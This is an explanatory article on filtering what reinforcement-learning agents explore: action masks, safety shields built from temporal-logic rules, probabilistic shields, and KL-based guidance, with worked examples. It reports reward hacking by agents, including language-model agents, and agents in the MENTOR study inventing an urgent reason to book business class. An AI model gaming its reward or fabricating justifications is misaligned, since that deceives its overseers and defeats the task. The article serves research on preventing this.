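# Human preferences as a filter on what an agent explores

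## Filtering what an agent tries and scoring what it achieves

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. The technique has produced programs that beat elite human players at Go, and since about 2022 it has been central to training language models to do what people want.

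People mostly guide such agents by outcome scoring, which means judging what the agent's behaviour achieved and training it to raise that score. They can also use exploration filters, which apply human judgment to limit or direct what the agent tries or learns from, instead of scoring what it achieves. For example, a supervisor can block a move before it happens, show the agent where to look, or leave an attempt out of the training data.

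### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of this kind of learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" stands for an assumption: the current state holds everything that matters for predicting what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards,

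$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the agent's task is to make it large on average. A large return can require a small reward now. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the case of a drone that provides wireless service from the air. With a low battery it earns more this minute by hovering over the crowd, and more in total by flying off to recharge.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, usually a set of probabilities over the available actions. Its value, J(π), is its average return. The agent does not start with a good policy, so it has to explore, trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them. The simplest method is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that random exploration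 spends much of its time in irrelevant regions and can end in damage or injury. People often know beforehand that a region is useless or dangerous, and exploration filters use that knowledge.

### Learning the score from human comparisons

When a game has a winner, the reward is easy to write down. Scrambling an egg is harder, to take an example from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their answer, now the standard form of outcome scoring, is to learn the reward from people. Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and trains on rewards that a neural network predicts. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks the better one. The network adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far, on the assumption that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

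$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Equal sums give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. They judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach the agent to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward by hand.

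The person in this scheme never explains how to do a backflip. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) say the main attraction is that learning what to achieve is separate from learning how to achieve it. They assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where that is true, the agent works out which of a thousand moves won the game, so no person has to. They add that methods requiring the person to know roughly the best behaviour typically do not lead to strongly superhuman performance. Anyone who filters exploration has to answer this objection, because a filter brings back the human ideas about how to do a task that outcome scoring had kept out of training.

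### When the score is wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. In a boat-racing game, an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A robot meant to grasp an object earned a high learned reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. Language models that can run code and edit files also hack rewards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists several reports of this, including one on OpenAI's o3 model from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

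Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal shape. A score and a true reward are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{score}(\pi) < J_{score}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{true}(\pi) > J_{true}(\pi')$$

so that a step up in score can be a step down in fact. Take a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally. If the score counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is the wrong way round. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a reversal, even though the score still ignores the kitchen.

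Such harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, some reversal will occur between a score and the true reward unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Considering only policies that score well, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not help. The researchers conclude that, in practice, developers who optimise rewards must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by controlling the optimisation. A filter limits the set of policies when it blocks actions, so this result is a fairly direct theoretical argument for filters.

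The theorem still applies after a filter removes a few actions, because what remains is a smaller decision problem. The filter therefore helps only if it happens to remove the policies on which score and purpose disagree badly. The theorem also shows only that a reversal is possible, and Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related objection that the definition leaves open whether the policy produced by training does good or harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the score earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving.

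Standard ways of improving exploration probably won't solve this problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not correct these failures and suggests that standard exploration fixes may not be enough. This is to be expected, because those fixes help an agent find high scores, including some that it would be better not to find.

### Where else human judgment can enter

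Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a human who sits between the agent and its environment and can alter the states the agent sees, the actions it sends and the rewards it receives. García and Fernández make a broader distinction between changing what the agent optimises and changing how it explores. They concede that the two overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

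Developers can intervene in five places besides the score. They can remove actions with an action mask, which lists the actions the agent may choose from in each situation. They can replace actions with a shield, a component that removes or swaps any action that could break a stated safety rule. Masks and shields are hard filters because they make some actions impossible to carry out. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method of replacement affects exploration. If the shield substitutes the nearest safe action, the agent's attempts cluster at the edge of the safe region, whereas substituting a random safe action spreads them evenly across it.

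Steering, or soft guidance, makes some of an agent's attempts more likely without forbidding any. People can steer by demonstrating a task, suggesting a direction, or supplying a reference policy, which is a trusted policy that training keeps the agent close to.

In step approval, a person judges a proposed step before anyone knows its consequences. Approval is a hard filter if the agent can't take the step without it. If the judgment is only used as a reward in training, it steers the agent instead. Screening happens after the agent has made its attempt. Developers leave flagged attempts out of the training update, neither rewarding nor punishing them. This changes only what the agent learns from, not what it is allowed to do during the attempt.

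A penalty is a negative reward for an unwanted action that the agent remains free to take. It belongs with outcome scoring, but builders often add one to a filter. In a small grid world that Abel and colleagues describe, the human blocks the agent from stepping into lava, leaving it on its square, and also gives it a reward of −200 or worse. The agent never falls in, and the penalty makes it less likely to try again.

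### How taking options away can help

A hard filter shrinks the set of policies from Π to a subset Π_F, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_F} J_{true}(\pi) \le \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_{true}(\pi)$$

The two sides are equal if a best policy survives the filter, and otherwise the left side is smaller. So a hard filter can never raise the best attainable true return, assuming the agent can see whatever the filter responds to. A supervisor who notices a cliff that the agent's sensors miss is adding information as well as a restriction. Soft guidance doesn't change the set of policies, so it doesn't change the maximum.

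But agents often fall short of the maximum, and a filter can bring them closer to it by speeding up learning. Abel and colleagues tested this on a taxi problem, in which an agent collects a passenger on a ten-by-ten grid and drives to a destination. Blocking the agent from dropping the passenger anywhere else closed off a large part of the state space and substantially raised cumulative reward with both learning algorithms they tested. In Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, they blocked paddle speeds above a limit. After 400,000 actions, the unblocked agent had nearly caught up in performance, but its total return over that period was around five times worse. A program did the blocking in these experiments, so they show how much correct blocks help, but not how often a person would block correctly.

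The person need not know the exact values. Suppose their estimate of each action's long-run value is off by at most m, and they block every action that looks more than 2m worse than the best-looking one. Abel and colleagues prove that the best action always survives, because it can look at most m too low while a rival looks at most m too high. Every surviving action is worth at most 4m less than the best. If m = 2, for instance, an action worth 2 and estimated at 4 can survive beside one worth 10 and estimated at 8. But a person who finds an unusual move absurd may undervalue it by far more than m, and may then block it even if it is the best action.

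A filter can also raise the agent's true return when the score is flawed. For example, an agent might have three routes to a goal. A routine route scores 10 and is worth 10. A good route that looks odd scores 14 and is worth 14. An exploit, which also looks odd, scores 20 but is worth −50. The agent searches well enough to find the highest-scoring route open to it.

| Filter | Route taken | Score | True return reached | Best attainable true return |
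|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Exploit | 20 | −50 | 14 |
| Blocks only the exploit | Odd good route | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Blocks everything odd | Routine route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks the odd good route, misses the exploit | Exploit | 20 | −50 | 10 |

No filter raises the last column above 14, which follows from the subset argument. But blocking the exploit raises the true return the agent reaches from −50 to 14, and even the crude filter that blocks everything odd raises it by 60.

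The crude filter makes a false block: it stops a good action, which lowers the true return by 4. The filter in the bottom row makes the same false block and also a missed block, letting through an action its makers would have wanted stopped. Its false block has no visible effect here because the agent heads for the exploit anyway. If the agent never discovered the exploit, the same filter would lower the true return from 14 to 10.

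Someone who looks only at the score would judge the filters backwards. The score is highest with no filter and with the worst filter, and the ideal filter lowers it by 6 points.

The value of crude blocking depends on how likely an exploit is. Suppose one exists with probability p and the reviewer cannot tell the two odd routes apart. Leaving everything open then yields 14 − 64p on average, and blocking everything odd yields 10, so blocking is better when p is above 1/16, a little over 6%. If exploits do less damage, or good odd routes are worth more, this threshold rises.

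To guarantee safety, the checks that Krasowski and colleagues survey may label a safe action unsafe but never the reverse, provided the model behind the check covers the real system. But if a check can clear only one or a few actions, the agent has too few options to compare and cannot learn properly.

### Measuring distance from a trusted policy

Soft guidance has no list of blocked routes, so developers need some other way to express how tightly it holds. The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which gives the departure of one probability distribution from another. For an agent's policy π and a reference policy π_ref in a given situation it is

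$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy takes the routine route 90% of the time and an unusual but good route 10% of the time, while the agent takes each half the time. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51. The order of the policies matters, since swapping them gives about 0.37. An agent that always took the unusual route would have a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30, from the reference policy. If the reference policy never takes the unusual route, any use of it by the agent makes the divergence infinite, so the soft guidance becomes a hard filter.

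*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training of language models on human feedback as maximising the learned reward minus β times this divergence. A larger β penalises departures from the reference policy more heavily. In the example, moving from 90/10 to 50/50 raises the average score from 10.4 to 12, a gain of 1.6 for a divergence of 0.51, so the move is worthwhile under this formula only if β is below about 3.1. The penalty is the same for a departure towards a brilliant route as for one towards an exploit, if both are equally unlikely under the reference policy.

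### Three questions to put to a filter

Leike and colleagues want machine learning to find solutions like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against all human advice and which turned the game in its favour, but they do not want an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. The difficulty is that the two can look equally strange before anyone has seen the outcome.

Evaluating a filter includes asking whether the agent still finds things its teachers would not have thought of, and whether it ends up better or worse at the task than it would have without the filter. Other questions are which good strategies the filter rules out and whether anyone would find out, since the agent never tries the strategies the filter blocks.

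Scoring outcomes alone can be a poor way to detect deceptive or unusual solutions. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a completely fabricated argument the same score. A filter can help because someone has to look at the attempt itself, and each blocked attempt can leave a record for people to study. But a filter can also make these solutions harder to notice if it stops the crude exploits and lets through the ones that look like routine work.

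## Shields built from written safety rules

People often know what an agent must not do before they know what it should do. For example, a car must stay on the road and a water tank must not overflow. If people write such a requirement down precisely, a program can work out which actions would break it and build a shield that blocks them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning and illustrated it with a hot-water tank.

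The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litres per second. It flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and not at all while the valve is closed. Switching wears the valve out, so each setting has to last at least three seconds. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. The agent has to learn to operate the valve in a way that uses little energy, and the shield has to keep the tank from overflowing or running dry in the meantime.

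### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false statements. G means "always" and X means "one step later", where a step here is one second:

$$G(level > 0) \land G(level < 100)$$
$$\land\; G((open \land X\,close) \rightarrow XX\,close \land XXX\,close)$$
$$\land\; G((close \land X\,open) \rightarrow XX\,open \land XXX\,open)$$

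The first line requires the level to stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres. The second requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. The third requires a valve that is closed now and open a second later to stay open for the same length of time.

The program also needs a model of how the valve affects the level. It uses a coarse one, called an abstraction, which contains the ranges of inflow and outflow but leaves out the heater. The model needs no probabilities. It has to include everything the real tank can do, and it may include things the real tank never does.

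The rule and the model together define a game between a controller and its environment. Every second, the environment picks a water level the model permits, and then the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The game for the tank has 602 states, including one for all violations and one for all events the model excludes.

The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking the rule, whatever the environment does. To find it, the program works backwards from the set of states that break the rule. It adds every state from which the environment can force the play into the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. The states outside the set are the winning region.

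Suppose the valve is open and has to stay open for one more second. The level can rise by 2 litres in that time, so the controller has already lost at 98 litres or more. With two seconds to go, it has lost at 96 or more. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, possibly at the full 2 litres per second with no outflow:

$$93 + 3 \times 2 = 99 < 100, \qquad 94 + 3 \times 2 = 100$$

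The level has to stay below 100 litres, so the shield prevents the controller from opening the valve above 93. A tank at 94 litres with a closed valve is still in the winning region, because the controller can leave the valve closed. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Closing it at 3 litres could therefore empty the tank, while closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

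A person watching the tank at 94 litres would see nothing wrong, because any overflow is still three seconds away. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which must brake long before it reaches the edge.

### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A preemptive shield acts before the agent chooses, giving it a list of the actions that stay inside the winning region. This list is an action mask computed from a rule. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, passing safe actions on unchanged and replacing unsafe ones. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then carries out the first safe one. Developers can add a post-posed shield to an agent that is already trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

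When a shield replaces an agent's action, the developers have to decide what the agent should learn about the action it originally chose. Suppose the agent chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield substitutes "close", which earns a reward. The developers can penalise "open", which teaches the agent to avoid it without the tank overflowing. Or they can credit "open" with the reward that "close" earned. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to the other, and its final policy may well include opening the valve at 95 litres.

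Under either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. A penalty makes unsafe choices less likely but may not eliminate them, and crediting them with the substitute's reward does not discourage them. The second option also makes unsafe policies harder to notice. A policy that tries to overfill the tank at every opportunity can score as well as one that never tries, so telling them apart requires a log of the shield's corrections.

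### What minimum interference proves

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent obeys the rule during and after training, as long as the environment behaves as the model permits. They also prove "minimum interference", which means that the shield blocks an action only when it has to. They show this by constructing, for any blocked action, an environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which the action has a nonzero chance of leading to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards.

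The blocked action might be safe in the actual tank. If the real outflow never falls below 0.5 litres per second, the level can rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, so opening the valve at 95 litres is safe. The shield still blocks it because the model allows for zero outflow. A more precise model would remove false blocks of this kind.

A wrong model is worse. If the valve can actually admit 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 100.5. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

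Minimum interference is also measured against the rule as written, even if the rule is too strict. If someone caps the level at 50 litres out of caution and the heater is cheapest to run at 80, the shield will rule out the best strategy while interfering as little as the rule allows.

### What the shielded agents learned

On the tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but the shielded ones took significantly less time. Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a simulated car to drive clockwise around a block. Its shield took two seconds to compute. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without rescued divers while it had oxygen to spare. The submarine followed both rules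 and scored about as well as it did without the shield.

In one grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. A shielded robot and an unshielded one without large penalties for unsafe actions reached the same reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties never did. In a second grid world, an opponent circled the middle of the grid. The only shielded robot to find the best path ranked three actions at each step and was not penalised when the shield corrected it. Versions that submitted a single action or were penalised for corrections settled on worse paths. Ranking helps because the robot can update its estimates of several actions after a single step.

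These results show that a shield doesn't have to make an agent less capable. But in the grid worlds and the car task, breaking the rule also lowered the agent's reward, so following the rule was mostly consistent with scoring well. The experiments don't test what happens when a rule forbids the highest-scoring strategy.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, report less favourable results for this type of shield. In FlappyBird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the shield prevented every unsafe action, but the agent never learned to play. They call the shield a crutch because the agent relied on it to stay safe and did not learn how to act in safe states. They also blame the way rewards were assigned: when the shield replaced an action, the agent's original choice was credited with the reward for the replacement. But some of the failures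 may have come from their safety rules. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, their rule covered only the angle of the pole, although the game also ends if the cart moves too far.

### Blocking actions that cannot be best

Politowicz and colleagues propose a shield that blocks more. They call an action "non-permissible" if it cannot lead to the best possible return, and their shield removes these actions along with the unsafe ones:

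$$A_{blocked}(s) = A_{unsafe}(s) \cup A_{non\text{-}permissible}(s)$$

The user writes the list directly, without needing a model or solving a game. In CartPole, once the pole has tipped more than 3 degrees, the shield blocks the agent from pushing the cart away from the side the pole is falling toward. In a lane-keeping task, once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, the shield reverses any steering that would take it further out.

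The shielded agent solved CartPole in 200 episodes, while the unshielded one had not solved it after 500. It learned lane keeping in 40 episodes. In *FlappyBird* it needed 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750, a smaller gain that still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

The method is faster but gives a weaker guarantee, because it assumes a deterministic environment and checks each action without planning ahead. A car that turns too late can still leave the road on its momentum, even if every later action is the safest available.

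A safety rule requires people to know which outcomes are unacceptable. A permissibility rule also requires them to know which moves can never belong to the best solution, and an unusual strategy is most likely to surprise them here. The *FlappyBird* rule, for example, forces the bird to flap whenever it is below the next gap, however far away the pipe is. This probably blocks some moves that it shouldn't, because a bird with plenty of time to recover loses nothing by dropping a little further. These mistakes did no visible harm because the bird had other good ways through, but in a task with only one good route, the same kind of mistake could block it.

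### Allowing a small amount of risk

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues block any action that might lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, this can rule out almost every action. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an agent whose only objective was reward in a small corridor with slippery cells and a pit. They compared the classical zero-risk shield with one they built from logged behaviour, which allows risky actions only while the overall probability of falling into the pit stays below a set limit.

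| Shield | Limit on risk | Share of the agent's choices allowed | Probability of falling into the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 12.5% |
| Classical | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Built from logs | 5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Built from logs | 10% | 20.2% | 10.0% |
| Built from logs | 20% | 96.8% | 12.5% |

The classical shield rejected 98% of the actions this agent chose. The newer shield rarely intervened when its limit was set to 20%, which the agent already met on its own.

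The simplest probabilistic shield applies a threshold to each action separately. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes it and then behaves as safely as possible:

$$risk(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_{min}(s')$$

Here p_min(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from the next state s′. The shield allows actions with a risk up to a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery grid beside lava, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

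A threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk, because small risks add up. If an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of disaster, every step passes a 1% threshold, but the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Heck and colleagues prove that this problem has no perfect solution. They consider an agent that enters one of two rooms, each with probability one half. Each room has a safe action and one that certainly ends in disaster, and the agent may run a total risk of at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is therefore acceptable, but one that takes it in both makes disaster certain. When the agent tries the dangerous action in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. Allowing the action in both rooms fails to limit the risk, while blocking it in either interferes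 with an acceptable policy. The classical shield can enforce a limit of zero risk without interfering with any safe policy, but once some risk is permissible, no shield of this kind can always do both.

### Keeping the best safe policy

A classical shield can also exclude the best policy when the limit applies to an average. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which the agent may incur an average cost of at most 0.5. The best policy within this limit chooses between a costly action and a safe one with equal probability. A classical shield blocks the costly action, so the agent can never find this policy.

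ProSh, their alternative, works on the probabilities of actions. The agent carries a budget for future cost, and a neural network trained alongside it, called a critic, estimates the lowest cost that can follow each action. If the agent's proposed mixture of actions would exceed the budget, the shield blends in just enough of the safest action. Suppose the proposal has an expected cost of 0.8, the safest action costs 0.2 and the budget is 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the shield gives the safest action a weight of

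$$\lambda = \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{0.8 - 0.2} = 0.5$$

and the mixture then costs exactly 0.5 on average.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this preserves the best safe policy in deterministic environments, up to the critic's error. If the critic is off by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by as much as 2Δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 can put the expected cost as much as 2 over budget.

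In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh exceeded the safety limit only occasionally and by small amounts during training. It earned more reward than several competing methods on Half Cheetah, a running task. In two tasks where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, it earned less reward than two standard algorithms that exceeded the limit. The only method that always stayed within the limit in those two tasks earned almost no reward.

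*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to environments with random outcomes. Its shield is provably safe and, under some technical conditions, allows a policy that earns nearly as much reward as any safe one. This is consistent with the two-room example because the agent gives the shield more information. With each action, the agent must declare how it will divide its remaining risk among the possible next states. An agent that plans to take the dangerous action only in the first room can assign that room a risk of 1 and the other a risk of 0, for an average of 0.5. The shield then has the plan for both rooms before the agent enters either.

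The robust shield also accounts for uncertainty about the environment. Samples give a range for each transition probability, and the shield uses the worst values in those ranges. With too few samples, the ranges in one version of *Pacman* were so wide that no shield could meet the required level of safety. As the number of samples grew, the rewards of agents with robust shields approached those of agents whose shields used the true probabilities. Agents whose shields used a single best estimate of each probability often earned high rewards, but they frequently missed the safety target with small and moderate samples.

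### Learning the shield during training

Those samples came from a simulator. If an agent has to collect them in the real world, the shield can hinder its own improvement. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that initially know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The method uses the agent's experience to narrow the probability estimates and recomputes the shield at regular intervals.

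Suppose the current estimate puts an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. The pessimistic shield doesn't distinguish between an untried action and one known to be dangerous. If it blocks the untried action, the agent collects no data about it, and the block can become permanent even if the action is safe.

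Brorholt and colleagues get around this by having the agent pick at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks, on 5% of steps. Without these random picks, the agent stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some tasks, but in two others the agent missed better ones.

An agent can earn much less reward when its shield lacks the true probabilities. In one task, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. Without a shield, it earned 30.35 on average, but its final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. A shield with the true probabilities cut unsafe episodes to 4.5%, and the agent earned 19.86. The adaptive shield, which lacked those probabilities, was about as safe, with 3.9% of episodes unsafe, but the agent earned only 8.27.

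Caution didn't always make the agent safer, either, because a filter that penalises uncertainty favours whatever the agent tried first. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered most of its data there. That route then looked safer than the less familiar alternatives, so the pessimistic shield kept the agent on it even though a safer route may have existed.

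How far ahead the shield looks, its horizon, also matters. In another task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping into an unsafe state. When the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the rewarding road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. At 100 steps, the shield kept the agent on the safe road, and its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

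### Company rules for language models that use tools

Language-model agents now book travel, order equipment and handle other office work by calling software tools. The rules for such work are usually in manuals for human staff, so someone has to translate them into a form a shield can enforce. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) largely automates this translation.

Their running example is a manual for business trips. The agent has to check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for trips under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. The first requirement becomes

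$$\neg(booked\_train \lor booked\_flight)\; W\; checked\_distance$$

where W, "weak until", forbids any booking until the distance check has happened. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

One language model translates the manual into rules like this, and another writes example sequences of tool calls and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program checks the rules against the labels. Where they conflict, the first model either revises the rule or contests the label by citing the manual, and a third model settles any remaining disputes. The process ends when the rules match the labels, or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove that the rules capture the whole manual. As with the water tank, flaws in the original description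 limit how good the shield can be.

MENTOR uses the finished rules to build a game between the agent and its environment, much as Alshiekh and colleagues did. It marks tool calls that would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, as well as calls that bring the task closer to completion. A separate solver checks the details of each call. For a 700 km trip from Toronto to Chicago, for example, the agent may book a flight but not a business-class ticket, because no urgent reason has been established. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason and then tried to book business class.

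Blocking alone guided these agents poorly, because they could repeat a forbidden call over and over and never finish the task. MENTOR therefore sends back advice with each block, such as which step the agent has to complete first. It also stops the agent from declaring the job finished while a required booking is missing. Developers with access to the model's word-by-word probabilities can combine a hard filter with soft guidance by suppressing the text of forbidden calls and making useful calls more likely.

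A manual like this prescribes how to do the work as well as what to achieve, so the shield will block a better procedure if it falls outside the rules. Companies often want this. The agent can still choose any call the rules allow, even one that does not advance the task.

Checking the procedure can also reveal mistakes that outcome scoring misses. Anand and colleagues found that the scorer of one existing benchmark accepted some incorrect runs because it did not check the relevant details of the tool calls. In their tests on three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work, agents with MENTOR followed the manuals considerably better than agents with no shield or with other safeguards. Small open-weight models with the shield followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

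## Action masks in games and operations planning

A shield derives its list of permitted actions from a safety rule and a model of the environment. In games and factories, the list often comes more directly, from the rules that determine which actions are possible at any moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game *Dota 2*, where a program has 1,837,080 actions to choose from. Most are impossible in any given situation. For instance, the program cannot buy an item until it has enough gold. Developers of programs for *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* used action masks to keep their agents from trying impossible moves.

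People can also use masks to exclude moves that are possible but look foolish. Unlike a mask that correctly excludes only impossible moves, this kind can rule out strategies, because it relies on someone's judgment of what is foolish.

### How a mask works inside a policy

A policy network usually produces a score for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

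$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{l_a}}{\sum_b e^{l_b}}$$

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1 and so a probability of 25%. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its logit with a huge negative number, such as −100,000,000, before the softmax. Its probability drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to about 33% each.

The mask also changes what the network learns. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, adjust the logits after each attempt. If the agent took action a and earned a return of G, the logit of a changes in proportion to G(1 − π(a)), and the logit of every other action b in proportion to −Gπ(b). Suppose the agent takes the first action and earns a return of 1. The four changes are then proportional to

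$$\text{without a mask: } (0.75,\; -0.25,\; -0.25,\; -0.25)$$
$$\text{with the mask: } (0.67,\; -0.33,\; 0,\; -0.33)$$

With the mask, the logit of the invalid action does not move.

Huang and Ontañón prove that these updates follow the true gradient of the masked policy's average return, even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem requires the action probabilities to be differentiable functions of the network's parameters. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable, so the theorem still applies. The proof does not cover how the network behaves if someone later removes the mask.

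### Masks against penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in µRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned a point whenever its worker harvested a resource and another when the worker brought it back to base. For each action, the agent had to choose the square of the unit that would carry it out, and usually only the squares holding the worker and the base were valid. A randomly chosen square was therefore valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map, which had 16 squares, and about 0.35% of the time on the largest, which had 576.

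One group of agents had a mask that covered the choice of unit and attack target. The others could choose any square and received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for an invalid action. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. The table gives average returns over four runs. A return of 40 counts as solving the task.

| Map | With mask | Best penalty setting | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
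| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On the larger maps, most penalised agents learned to stop choosing invalid units but hardly ever harvested anything. Even on the smallest map, agents with a 1-point penalty earned nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that this penalty discouraged exploration. On the 10 × 10 map, agents without a mask needed 1.6% to 3.4% of their training time to find the first reward, while masked agents needed 0.05%.

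After training, the researchers removed the mask and tested the agents again. The agents still harvested some resources but wasted most of their actions. On the 16 × 16 map, they selected an invalid unit about 165 times per game, and each game lasted at most 200 steps.

Another variant applied the mask when choosing actions but ignored it when calculating updates. On the smallest map, this agent averaged 59.6 because it learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. The correctly masked agent could have made the same trip but stayed at 40, so an agent can miss a better strategy even when its filter allows it. But the variant was less reliable. Its policy changed sharply between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the correct method.

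### How an action can disappear before the agent needs it

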